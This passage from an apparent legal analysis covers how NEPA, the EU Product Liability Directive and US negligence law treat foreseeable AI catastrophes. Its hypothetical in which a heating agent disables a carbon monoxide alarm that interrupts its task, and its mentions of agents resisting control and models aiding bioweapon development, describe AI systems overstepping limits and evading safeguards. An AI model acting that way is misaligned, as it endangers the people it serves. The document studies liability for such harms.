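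The court had held only that the NRC could not refuse to consider terrorism at all. In a supplementary assessment in 2007, the NRC's staff chose "plausible" attacks with the help of intelligence agencies and kept the details secret. They concluded that even the most severe of these would probably expose the nearest resident to well below 5 rem of radiation, the annual limit for American nuclear workers. They found no significant impact, so the NRC did not write a full impact statement.

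The Mothers for Peace had proposed a worse scenario, in which an attacker sets fire to the fuel's zirconium cladding and contaminates a wide area. The NRC refused to hold even a closed hearing on it. The Ninth Circuit accepted this refusal in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011), although it recognised that the group's lawyer and expert might have had the necessary security clearances. NRC staff had assured the Commission that they knew about such fires and that their conclusion stood. To win, the group would have had to show that the NRC had chosen the wrong scenarios, even though the group did not know what those scenarios were.

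In *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), the Ninth Circuit confirmed that the Navy had to address the possibility of a terrorist attack on a site it owned in downtown San Diego. The court quoted the Navy's assessment, which had called the risk "too speculative, remote, and removed" to merit further analysis, but still upheld the Navy's finding of no significant impact.

### The same question in New Jersey

New Jersey asked the NRC to study an aircraft attack on the Oyster Creek nuclear plant before renewing the plant's licence for 20 years. The state argued that after September 11 such an attack was plainly foreseeable. In *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009), the Third Circuit ruled against the state without deciding whether an attack was foreseeable, because it thought the NRC's decision would not be the legal cause of the damage.

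The Third Circuit relied on a 1983 case about restarting the Three Mile Island plant, in which the Supreme Court held that the NRC need not study local residents' fear of another accident. NEPA covers only effects with a "reasonably close causal relationship" to the agency's action. According to the Third Circuit, that relationship extends roughly as far as the agency's control. The NRC controls the equipment in a plant but not the airspace above it. An aircraft attack would require both a criminal act and a failure by the agencies responsible for preventing it.

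The judges supported this with negligence law, under which a third party's independent crime can break the chain of causation. They noted that nobody had ever attacked a nuclear plant from the air, which made an attack "extraordinary". The lack of earlier attacks therefore counted against New Jersey, but only as one of several factors in deciding who was responsible for the harm.

The Legal Planet blog post *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) criticised the ruling for ignoring NEPA's purposes. The objection is fair because the NRC would only have had to study an attack, not pay for the damage as a negligent defendant would. But the court reasoned that agencies have limited staff and should not spend their time on dangers that others are better placed to prevent.

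The court's other reason for ruling against New Jersey is more convincing. The NRC had already studied severe accidents and concluded that sabotage would release no more radiation than one of those, and New Jersey offered no evidence to the contrary. As with the benefits agency and its AI model, an assessor can often describe the consequences of a disaster without knowing the cause. This only works if the accident study is sound.

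Outside the Ninth Circuit, the NRC continued to treat an attack on a nuclear site as too remote to study, so for a time the requirement to study that risk depended on which state the site was in.

### New text, no regulations and more deference

Congress amended NEPA in June 2023 in a law on the federal debt limit. An impact statement must now cover the "reasonably foreseeable environmental effects" of a project, a phrase that had previously come from regulations and court decisions. Congress did not define the phrase or mention catastrophes. It limited most statements to 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex projects, and normally gave agencies two years to write them. An agency deciding whether it needs a full statement can decline to do new research if the cost or delay would be unreasonable, which is easier to establish than "exorbitant" cost.

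The Council's regulations still contained the definition that included catastrophes in January 2025 (FindLaw, *Incomplete or unavailable information*). The Council then withdrew all its NEPA regulations, effective 11 April 2025, after an order from President Trump. In November 2024, a panel of the appeals court in Washington had said that the Council never had the power to make binding rules, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether that is right (Holland & Knight, 2025). Each agency now follows its own procedures and can keep, change or omit the sentence about catastrophes.

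The Supreme Court's latest decision makes it harder to challenge an agency for omitting an effect from its impact statement. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would connect Utah's oil fields to the national network. The Surface Transportation Board had approved the railway after writing an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, which said little about the extra drilling at one end of the line and the extra refining at the other. The appeals court thought these effects were reasonably foreseeable and sent the case back for the Board to study them. SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* records that the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court by eight votes to none on 29 May 2025, although three of the eight justices joined a separate opinion.

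The majority held that an agency need not analyse the effects of separate projects, particularly ones it has no authority to regulate, and that it has broad latitude to draw a "manageable line", as Sidley explains. An effect can therefore be foreseeable and still fall outside the assessment. The Third Circuit took a similar approach in the New Jersey case.

*Seven County* may not have overturned the Diablo Canyon decision, because a terrorist attack is not a separate project and the NRC does regulate how plants protect themselves from intruders. A court could still require the NRC to consider a ground assault while excusing it from studying an attack by aircraft. The wording of an agency's refusal also matters. *NEPA Declawed* (Zeeh 2026) distinguishes questions of law, which judges decide for themselves, from the amount of detail in a statement, which the agency decides. A court would therefore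 decide for itself whether an agency was right that NEPA never covers terrorism, but would probably defer to an agency that said it had considered terrorism and found the risk small.

### The agency's decision

Since 1978, federal agencies have usually made the final judgement about catastrophic risks. Courts have sometimes made an agency consider one, as in the first Diablo Canyon case, but the agency then chose the scenarios, judged the evidence and decided whether the risk was significant. Two attorneys at the Pacific Legal Foundation, which litigates against government regulation, write in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) that the Supreme Court has never ruled in favour of a NEPA challenge.

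In a passage quoted by Mondaq, Justice Kavanaugh complained that intrusive lower-court rulings had made agencies fear litigation and so spend ever more time on their reviews. Fear of losing in court probably led agencies to add more to their impact statements than judges ever ordered, and *Seven County* has reduced that fear.

The attorney Tsuda argued that courts and agencies wrongly read NEPA as giving no coherent instructions about unlikely catastrophes. Tsuda would limit the damage from mistaken predictions by restricting an agency's power to act where a mistake would do the most harm. This would be a large change, because NEPA has only ever controlled what agencies study.

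### How far the comparison with AI goes

In *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (2017), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst proposed that police forces write "algorithmic impact statements", modelled on NEPA's, before adopting software that predicts crime. He was more cautious about private firms in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), because the people who build a system have expertise and information that nobody else has, and so will inevitably have discretion over what the assessment contains. He expects the profit motive and the fear of liability to make it difficult, at least in the short term, to get firms to consider harms early. He is more hopeful that assessments will leave a record policymakers can learn from.

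The history of NEPA supports his concern about discretion, and Diablo Canyon suggests that the problem will be worst for catastrophic risks. A developer that tests whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon has good reason not to publish the questions or the answers. Outsiders will then be in much the same position as the Mothers for Peace. But the Ninth Circuit's point that secrecy need not stop outsiders from contributing information applies here too, because a virologist can suggest a test to a developer without seeing the results.

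The court's argument from consistency also applies to AI companies. A company that spends heavily on preventing its model from helping terrorists will find it awkward to tell a regulator that the danger is pure conjecture. But not every precaution will create a new legal duty. In a case about Trident missiles, the Ninth Circuit held that planning for an accident did not by itself oblige the Navy to assess one under NEPA.

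The 1986 test is harder to apply to AI. It relied on methods that scientists generally accept, and ecologists had long been counting fish and deer. Methods for testing AI models are much newer, and researchers still disagree about what some of the results mean. A strict reading of the test could exclude a risk because the field is young, even when there is good evidence for the risk. The Council's mention of peer review and literature searches suggests a looser reading, which AI research could satisfy.

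The New Jersey decision is a weak precedent for AI developers who want to exclude misuse from their assessments. The NRC could not restrict flights over Oyster Creek, whereas a developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how people use it, or decide not to release it. A developer has much less control after publishing the model's weights, but it also decides whether to publish them.

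Assessors can also choose the wrong things to measure. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and colleagues (2021) compare AI with other fields that use impact assessments. They warn that organisations may define an algorithm's "impacts" using metrics that suit the organisation but are far removed from the harm people experience. If the harm is a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, there are no victims to point out that the metric is wrong.

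The biggest difference is who can object. NEPA binds only federal agencies, so it does not apply when a private company releases a model without needing federal approval. The disputes over the ski resort, the nuclear plants and the railway all reached the courts because a citizens' group, a state or a county could find out what an agency had omitted and sue. Someone who thought an assessment under Article 27 of the EU AI Act had ignored a possible disaster would see at most a summary and have no clear right to challenge the assessment in court.

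## The EU Product Liability Directive and undiscoverable defects

NEPA makes agencies study possible disasters but does not make anyone pay for them. Product liability law, by contrast, makes a manufacturer compensate people injured by its defective product even if it was careful, so they do not have to prove what anyone should have foreseen. What people could have known matters mainly through a defence that excuses the manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect.

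The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends these rules to software. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that reach the EU market, or that a business first uses there, after 8 December 2026. The original text applied only after 9 December, and the 1985 directive covers only products from before 9 December, so neither law would have covered products launched on that day. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap.

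AI products already on sale stay under the 1985 rules at first. But the recitals of the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treat a substantial change as a new launch on the day it happens, whether it comes from a software update or from an AI system's continuous learning. An agent launched in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules with its next major update.

### Which AI systems are products

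The Directive treats AI systems as products, whether they run on the customer's device or in the cloud, and their developers as manufacturers. It has no list of high-risk uses and no threshold of computing power, so it covers a small company's scheduling agent as well as the most capable models. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects.

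Services and information are not products, and the distinction will cause disputes. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) suggests asking whether the customer uses the software as a tool or the provider uses it to deliver a service. A court would consider who chose the software, who decides when to run it, who writes the prompts and who checks the output. Under this test, a chatbot offered to consumers is a product. An agent that runs a customer's errands probably is too, although the less the customer supervises it, the more it resembles a service.

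A developer whose model told a terrorist how to grow a pathogen might argue that the harm came from information, which a recital to the Directive excludes. But the recital's examples are media files, e-books and source code, which are fixed content, whereas a model composes its answers. The European Law Institute leaves national courts to decide whether the public may expect a chatbot not to give advice on suicide, which assumes that a dangerous answer can be a defect.

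### When an AI system is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that EU or national law requires. Courts must judge this by what the public at large is entitled to expect, considering all the circumstances, including nine that the article lists. Two of the nine use the words "reasonably foreseeable". One is the use of the product, and the other is the effect on it of other products that people are likely to use with it. Article 7 does not apply those words to the defect or the injury. For example, the maker of a household robot can foresee that families will use it around children. If the robot then mistakes a child for a cushion, it can be defective even though its maker never imagined that mistake.

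Under the Directive, foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A manufacturer cannot protect itself by listing every conceivable danger, because warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe. The Directive is stricter here than Article 9 of the AI Act, which often lets providers deal with misuse through instructions.

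The Directive does not settle whether a developer is liable when someone uses its model to commit a crime. Under one recital, foreseeable use includes use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". The AI Act's recital on misuse has nearly the same phrase without "lawful". Making a biological weapon would therefore probably not be a foreseeable use of a model, however predictable. But Article 13 does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party contributed to the harm, and the recitals give the example of someone exploiting a security flaw. If the public is entitled to expect a model to refuse to help with such weapons, a model that helps is defective, and the terrorist's crime does not reduce the developer's liability.

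Article 7 also requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after launch. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". A developer sued in negligence might plead that nobody could predict what its system would learn, but under the Directive that unpredictability supports the claim against the developer.

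How much safety the public may expect is still unsettled. Izquierdo Grau (2024), in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, reports proposals to treat an AI system as defective only if an alternative design could have reduced or avoided the harm at a reasonable cost. It is unclear whether EU courts may weigh costs and benefits in this way. The answer could decide a case about a rare failure that nobody knows how to prevent. The system would not be defective under the cost test, but the public might still be entitled to expect that it would not kill anyone. The European Law Institute cautions that the standard is not absolute safety, since software errors are largely unavoidable.

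### What an injured person can recover

Only individuals have a right to compensation, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself, a larger product that the manufacturer built it into, and property used exclusively for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

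Pure financial loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. If a defective AI agent blacked out a city, people injured as a result could claim compensation, but a factory could not claim for a week's lost production.

The Directive, like negligence law, does not compensate anyone for a catastrophe that has not happened, even if it is foreseeable. Article 5 gives a right to compensation only to a person who "suffers damage". A virologist who could prove that next year's model will cause an epidemic would therefore have no right to compensation today.

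The 1985 directive let member states cap a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from identical items with the same defect, at no less than 70 million ECU (the unit that preceded the euro). The new Directive drops this option, and its recitals rule out financial ceilings, so the size of a catastrophe does not limit a manufacturer's liability. The company might still go bankrupt long before it had paid everyone. The Directive allows states to create compensation schemes for that situation, preferably without public money, but does not require them to.

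### The development risk defence

Under the development risk defence in Article 11(1)(e), a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Izquierdo Grau traces the defence to the scandal over thalidomide, a drug sold in Germany from 1957 and prescribed for nausea in pregnancy. It caused malformations in some 4,000 babies. A 1976 proposal would have made manufacturers liable even for defects that nobody could detect, but the European Parliament wanted to exempt such defects. In 1985 the member states compromised by including the defence and letting each state opt out.

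The leading case on whose knowledge counts is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). British law excused a producer if a producer of similar goods could not have been expected to discover the defect. The European Commission argued that this turned strict liability into negligence, because a company could escape by showing that it had taken its industry's usual precautions. The court explained how the defence works, but dismissed the action because the Commission had not shown that British courts would apply the words that way and had cited no British judgment that did.

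The court presumes that the manufacturer had the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time, in any field. What the company itself knew or could have known is irrelevant, and so is industry practice, so a manufacturer could not argue, as the hospital in *Roe* did, that it followed common practice. The constructive knowledge standard in negligence is less demanding, because a reasonable developer does not have to have read everything.

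The one limit is that the knowledge must have been "accessible" when the product was launched. The court did not define the word and left the difficulties to national courts. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the court, had given the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes in Chinese in a local journal, whose work a European manufacturer would not be expected to know. Izquierdo Grau thinks machine translation has made such excuses harder to sustain. In AI, where most published research appears online in English, secrecy is a bigger obstacle than language. If one laboratory finds a dangerous behaviour in its own tests and does not disclose it, the knowledge is inaccessible to its competitors, but the laboratory itself could hardly plead that the defect was undiscoverable.

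The new Directive keeps this standard but applies it over a longer period. In the 1985 text, only knowledge at the time of launch counted. Article 11(1)(e) adds "the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control", and a manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates, directly or through someone else. The developer of a cloud-based model can normally do this until it retires the model.

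The article is loosely drafted. It joins the launch and the period of control with "or", so a manufacturer might claim that it only has to prove the defect was undiscoverable at launch. The recital on the defence mentions only the period of control, which suggests that the defect must have been undiscoverable throughout that period. This reading also fits Article 11(2), under which a manufacturer in control of its software cannot escape liability by showing that the defect arose after launch. A court would presumably disregard knowledge gained after the injury, since it could not have prevented the injury.

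The defence covers only undiscoverable defects, so a manufacturer cannot use it for a defect that it knows about but does not know how to fix. Under Article 9(3) of the AI Act, by contrast, a provider may not have to act on a risk that it cannot reasonably reduce.

### Does a disputed warning make a defect discoverable?

Many of the AI failures that worry researchers are disputed, in that somebody has published a warning and others have replied that it is mistaken or exaggerated. The court did not address disputed risks in 1997, but Tesauro did. He thought that a single isolated opinion that a product might be dangerous would defeat the defence, because the manufacturer no longer faced an unforeseeable risk. The court approved another part of his reasoning without adopting that one. Applied literally to AI, his view would nearly abolish the defence, because people have published predictions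 of almost every kind of failure.

Recent scholars have written more about AI's unpredictability than about disputed papers, but their positions imply different answers about whether published research matters to the defence. According to Izquierdo Grau, few authors have considered how the defence applies to AI, and most who have want to deny it to manufacturers. They reason that a company that sells an inherently unpredictable product must accept that risk. On this view, it hardly matters whether anyone published a warning. Izquierdo Grau, writing about the 2022 proposal for the Directive, reaches a similar result by arguing that AI is less unpredictable than it seems, because its decisions depend on its data and on how people use it, and that the remaining unpredictability is a known risk of every AI product. Other authors, writing about self-driving vehicles, expect the defence to play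 "a key role" despite its very high requirements, especially where a learning algorithm proves inadequate. On their view, a court would have to examine what the research had shown by the relevant date.

Much of this disagreement is about how specifically to describe the defect. The defence always fails if the defect is "the agent may behave unpredictably", because everyone has known that for years. With a narrower description, such as "the agent switches off alarms that interrupt its task", a court has to decide when anyone could have discovered the defect.

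There is some precedent for holding a manufacturer liable when it knew of a risk only in general terms. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the English High Court found the suppliers of infected blood liable to patients who caught hepatitis C. For part of the period, no test could detect the virus in a particular bag, but doctors already knew that some blood carried it, and the judge held that the defence for undiscoverable defects did not cover a known risk. However, the doctors knew which disease the blood might carry. Knowing only that an AI system might do something unexpected is more like knowing that medicines can have side effects. If such general knowledge ruled out the defence, no drug company could ever have used it, even though drugs were the reason for having it.

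The wording of Article 11 supports a position in between. The question is whether the defect "could be discovered", which depends more on what a warning enables others to find than on how many believe it. If a paper describes a test that would have revealed the behaviour in the manufacturer's product, the defect was discoverable even if most of the field thought the paper was wrong. A first-principles argument that capable agents will resist control does not show a manufacturer what to test. In *Pfizer*, the court similarly distinguished disputed evidence from conjecture, although that case was about what public authorities may ban.

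A warning of this kind does not need to explain why the behaviour occurs, because an engineer can find a defect by testing without understanding its cause. The lack of an agreed mechanism is therefore a weaker objection under the Directive than in negligence, where it is serious.

### An agent that switches off an alarm

Suppose a research group publishes a paper in January 2027 about AI agents that control household equipment. In a simulated house, one agent switched off sensors whose alarms kept interrupting its work. Two other groups fail to reproduce the result, and critics blame the artificial set-up. In June 2027 a company starts selling an agent that manages heating and ventilation. The agent runs in the cloud, and the company updates it monthly. During 2028, four more groups find the same behaviour in commercial agents. In September 2028 the company's agent disables a carbon monoxide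 alarm while a boiler is leaking, and the gas leaves a tenant with brain damage.

Most of the tenant's claim is straightforward. The agent is a product, brain damage is a personal injury, and the public is entitled to expect that a heating agent will not turn off a carbon monoxide alarm. The company's best chance is the development risk defence, which depends on the date and on what makes a defect discoverable.

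| What makes a defect discoverable | At launch, June 2027 | At the injury, September 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Any published warning | The defence fails | The defence fails |
| A published method that would have revealed the defect | The defence fails if the January test would have worked on this agent | The defence fails |
| Broad agreement among scientists | The defence succeeds | The defence fails |

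If the method is what matters, the failed replications are important evidence of what could be discovered in June 2027. The company can argue that two competent groups looked for the behaviour and did not find it. The tenant can reply that those groups used weaker models, and that the published test would have revealed the behaviour in this agent in an afternoon. The company bears the burden of proof, which will be harder to meet if it never ran the test.

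The defence fails on every view by September 2028, which is probably the relevant date because the company still controls the agent. The company's good faith at launch does not help it, nor does the fact that nobody there had read the papers. If the alarm had failed in July 2027, the whole case would have depended on one disputed paper.

The result might be different if the company had sold the same agent in a form it could not update. Its control would have ended at launch, so later research would not have counted. The Directive therefore gives manufacturers a reason to give up control of their products, which is unfortunate because a manufacturer that can still update an agent can make it safer. Other laws weaken this incentive, such as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to provide security updates. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot change the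 copies people have already downloaded, and courts may have to decide whether offering a new version is enough to keep the old one within the developer's control.

The number of victims does not affect the defence. If the agent had disabled alarms in 10,000 homes on the same night, the company would have had to prove the same things.

### Proving the claim

The tenant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, without being able to see how the agent works. To make this easier, the Directive lets a claimant who shows that a claim is plausible ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs, with protection for trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the agent obviously malfunctioned during reasonably foreseeable use, or if it did not meet a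 mandatory safety requirement designed to prevent the kind of damage the tenant suffered. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

Foreseeability can also matter through the presumption about safety rules. Once Article 9 of the AI Act applies, a provider that failed to examine a reasonably foreseeable risk of a high-risk system could face a presumption that the system was defective if that risk led to an injury.

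Liability for an unprecedented disaster would be harder to prove. Courts must presume a causal link when the damage is typical of the defect, but under the recitals they judge what is typical primarily from similar cases, and there would be none. The victims would have to rely on Article 10(4), under which a claimant who faces "excessive difficulties" because of technical or scientific complexity only has to show that the defect, or the causal link, is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology, and under them the claimant should not have to explain how the AI system works.

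National rules on causation may favour the manufacturer. EU law does not define the causal link. The European Law Institute explains that member states may require the damage to be a foreseeable or direct consequence of the defect, as long as this does not make the Directive ineffective. A developer that had lost the development risk defence could therefore still argue that a mass disaster was too remote from the known defect. This argument would be strongest where a user or a criminal made the decision that led directly to the harm.

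### Differences between member states

The Directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in force by 9 December 2026. In September, Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia) and twelve with draft laws. The German parliament passed its law on 8 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). As of 4 December, Austria had published a ministry draft but had no government bill before parliament. In a state that misses the deadline, an injured person cannot enforce the Directive directly against a company. Courts there must apply existing national law and interpret it in line with the Directive as far as they can.

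States generally may not adopt rules that are stricter or more lenient than the Directive's, but Article 18 lets them remove the development risk defence. A state that already excludes the defence can keep that rule by notifying the Commission. A new exclusion must be proportionate, serve the public interest and apply only to specific categories of product. The state must also wait up to six months while the Commission considers whether to give a non-binding opinion.

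Lanphear and colleagues report that Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether, so the company in the example could not use it there at either date. Hungary restricts the defence for medicines, and Germany denies it for products of genetic engineering. The drafts in Denmark, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic kept the defence, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026). None of these surveys mentions an exclusion for AI. Izquierdo Grau considers it essential that states be able to exclude the defence for AI, but recognises that victims of the same product could then get different results in different countries.

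Finland and Sweden also propose to drop the word "excessive" from the "excessive difficulties" test, which would make it easier for claimants to benefit from the presumption. The Directive expressly allows the changes to the defence but not this one, and Lanphear and colleagues expect that courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people bring fault-based claims, in which the claimant must prove that someone was careless. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, which leaves the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive as the two key instruments, according to Bird & Bird's *AI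 Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*.

The withdrawal makes little difference to the tenant, who can claim without proving fault. It matters more to victims whose losses the Product Liability Directive does not cover, such as the factory that lost a week's production in the blackout. The factory would have to sue under national law. In a fault-based claim, it would usually have to prove what a reasonable developer should have foreseen, without the help the withdrawn proposal would have given.

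## Negligence claims against AI developers in US courts

The tenant in the European example could win without proving that anyone had been careless, but an American tenant with the same injury might have to prove it. US states also have strict product liability, but courts have not settled whether software is a product. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan considers ordinary negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

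Negligence is mainly state law, which judges have developed case by case. A plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach in fact caused an injury, and that the breach and the injury were connected closely enough for the law to impose liability (proximate cause). Foreseeability affects duty, breach and proximate cause, and a developer defeats the claim if the plaintiff fails to prove any one of them.

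### Duty, breach and proximate cause

Abungu imagines a hospital that lets an AI agent schedule its operations. The agent wrongly moves an urgent heart patient down the list, the patient dies, and the family sues the developer.

A judge decides whether the developer owed the patient a duty of care. If the judge finds no duty, the case ends without a jury, sometimes before the family has seen any of the developer's internal documents.

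If the developer owed a duty of care, a jury normally decides whether the developer breached it. The jurors consider how likely and how severe the foreseeable injuries were, and what precautions the developer could have taken. The developer need not have foreseen the exact injury that occurred. The legal scholar Jonathan Cardi gives the example of two friends who drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they are equally negligent because each exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

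Proximate cause is also usually a question for the jury, which asks whether the actual injury was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk. A claim can fail because the type of injury was unforeseeable, the chain of events was too strange, or the victim was outside the group at risk (the problem in *Palsgraf*, although Cardozo treated it as a matter of duty). Courts sometimes find an injury foreseeable even when the events leading to it were strange. In *Bunting v. Hogsett*, which Abungu cites, a collision sent a railway engine careering around a circular track and into a second crash that injured a passenger, and the court held that the injury was foreseeable.

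A negligence claim that fails on duty has wider consequences than one that fails on a later element. If a judge rules that developers owe hospital patients no duty, it becomes hard for any patient in the state to sue, while a jury's finding that one scheduling error was unforeseeable decides only that case.

### How the states differ on duty

In 2011 Cardi published a survey of how courts in every US jurisdiction use foreseeability to decide whether a defendant owed a duty of care. According to Abungu's account of the survey, nearly all of them use it, and they often call it the most important factor, but they disagree about what has to be foreseeable. Roughly equal numbers of courts emphasise the harm, the harm to the particular plaintiff, the risk, or foreseeability in general.

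Courts also differ on how specifically they describe the harm that must be foreseeable. Most examine the particular plaintiff's injury or risk. Others ask whether the injury falls within a class of risk that the defendant created. This test sounds broader, but judges applying it often return to the details of the case. Only a handful of courts consistently ask whether the conduct created some general range of harm and leave the rest to the jury.

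Abungu finds that little has changed since 2011, except that a few more states have stopped considering foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists. Kentucky did so largely because its judges had been ending too many cases before trial. Abungu identifies three main approaches, which the table applies to the hospital case.

| Approach to duty | Example states | What the judge considers | The hospital case |
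|---|---|---|---|
| Courts presume a duty | Oregon | Almost nothing about foreseeability | Goes on to breach |
| Courts presume a duty unless policy is against it | Iowa, Nebraska | Whether there is a good reason to exempt the defendant | Goes on unless, for example, the judge thinks that open-ended liability would cost healthcare too much |
| The facts decide | New York | The relationship between the parties, the harm and the context | May end if the judge thinks that nobody could have predicted this error |

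### How the description decides the case

If a patient's family sues the developer of a hospital's scheduling agent over an error that harmed the patient, the family's lawyer will say anyone could foresee that a scheduling agent might harm a patient by scheduling badly. The developer's lawyer will say that an unusual interaction between the agent's planning process and the hospital's data produced an error nobody had seen before. Both descriptions are true, and no rule determines which one a court must use, so the court's choice between them often decides the case.

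Courts have a good deal of freedom in deciding what is foreseeable. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think it would be unfair or undesirable to hold the defendant liable. The paper says it is unclear how courts will apply the concept to AI and predicts that states will differ, as they have over whether gun manufacturers are liable for mass shootings.

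AI developers benefit more than most defendants when courts define the harm narrowly, since they can nearly always describe it in enough detail that nobody predicted it. Several scholars therefore argue that courts should define the harm broadly.

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) thinks that AI agents require only limited adjustments to tort law. He argues that they mostly resemble traditional products and that courts have dealt with similar difficulties before. In medical malpractice cases, for example, it is often uncertain whether better treatment would have saved the patient. According to Abungu's summary of his position, a developer can be liable as long as a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm.

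In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil argues that courts should adopt a "capacious" test of foreseeability at the proximate cause stage. Under this test, a developer that could reasonably anticipate the general risk would not escape liability merely because the specific harm was unexpected. This would matter most for failures that are hard to predict in detail, such as criminal misuse or a model pursuing goals that its developer did not intend.

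Abungu would change the law on duty, where claims can fail before a jury hears them, and leave breach and proximate cause as they are. He argues that AI systems are opaque and unpredictable because developers make them so. He borrows an example from Andrew Selbst and colleagues, in which an engineer defines a coffee machine as something that turns water and beans into coffee. The engineer chose to leave the source of the water out of that definition. Similarly, developers choose designs that perform well over designs that people can understand, and they choose to let agents act without supervision. In his view, they should not be able to use the resulting unpredictability as a defence.

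The argument is stronger for autonomy than for opacity. A developer can decide whether its agent needs a nurse's approval before it postpones an operation. It has less choice about opacity, because the transparent alternatives that Abungu mentions, such as simple decision trees, cannot do most of what people want from an AI agent. Often a developer could avoid opacity only by not building the agent, and Weil points out that courts do not generally treat that as a precaution that reasonable care requires. Still, a developer that sells an opaque agent knows it cannot fully predict what the agent will do, which is a reason for more testing and tighter limits.

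### Does a broad category make everything foreseeable?

Abungu proposes that, when deciding whether a duty of care exists, courts treat any personal injury from an AI agent's misuse, misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) or malfunction as foreseeable. An obvious objection is that these categories cover almost every way an agent could hurt someone, so foreseeability would exclude almost nothing. The scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating consider duties that ignore foreseeability unreasonably burdensome, and doubt that they would produce any extra care, because nobody can guard against what they cannot anticipate.

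Abungu replies that his proposal has two limits. It covers only personal injury, so a factory that lost a week's production in a blackout could not rely on it. And a developer that owes a duty can still avoid liability by persuading the jury that it took reasonable care or that the specific harm was not a foreseeable consequence of what it did.

The objection is right that foreseeability would place almost no limit on duty under the proposal, but the reply shows that this need not lead to unlimited liability. If courts also adopted Weil's broad test of proximate cause, breach would be the main limit left. The family would still normally have to identify something that a reasonable developer would have done differently. For catastrophic risks, the main effect of Abungu's rule would be that if an agent helped to start an epidemic, a judge could not dismiss a claim on the ground that nothing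 like it had happened before.

### When a small chance justifies a precaution

Once a harm is foreseeable, the jury has to decide what a reasonable developer would have done about it. The best-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), in which a barge broke away from a pier and sank while the attendant who might have saved it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L).

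Suppose that a developer could spend $2 million on a system that blocks requests for help with making dangerous pathogens. Without it, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that someone will use the model to start an epidemic that causes a loss of $500 billion, which is roughly 50,000 deaths valued at $10 million each. The expected loss is:

P × L = 1/100,000 × $500 billion = $5 million

The precaution costs $2 million, so the developer should take it, even though the epidemic has only a 0.001% chance of happening. A low probability therefore does not excuse a developer if the loss is large enough.

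This assumes that the blocking system always works. If it would stop only a quarter of the attempts, it would prevent an expected loss of $1.25 million, which is less than its $2 million cost. It has to prevent at least 40% of the expected loss to justify that cost. The burden also includes losses to other people. If the system blocks vaccine researchers and costs them $4 million worth of work, the total burden is $6 million and the developer does not owe the precaution. Ramakrishnan regards the ability to count a model's benefits to other people as one of the main advantages of negligence over stricter forms of liability.

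The answer also depends heavily on P, which nobody can measure for an event that has never happened. If P is 1 in 250,000, the expected loss is exactly $2 million. If P is 1 in a million, the expected loss is $500,000, and the developer need not spend the money. Competent experts could easily disagree about P by more than this factor of four.

A developer can also make P look smaller than it is by describing the disaster too specifically. The chance that a particular chemist in a particular town will misuse the model next March is tiny. But the blocking system would work against anyone who tried, so the jury should add up the chances of all the attacks the system would prevent.

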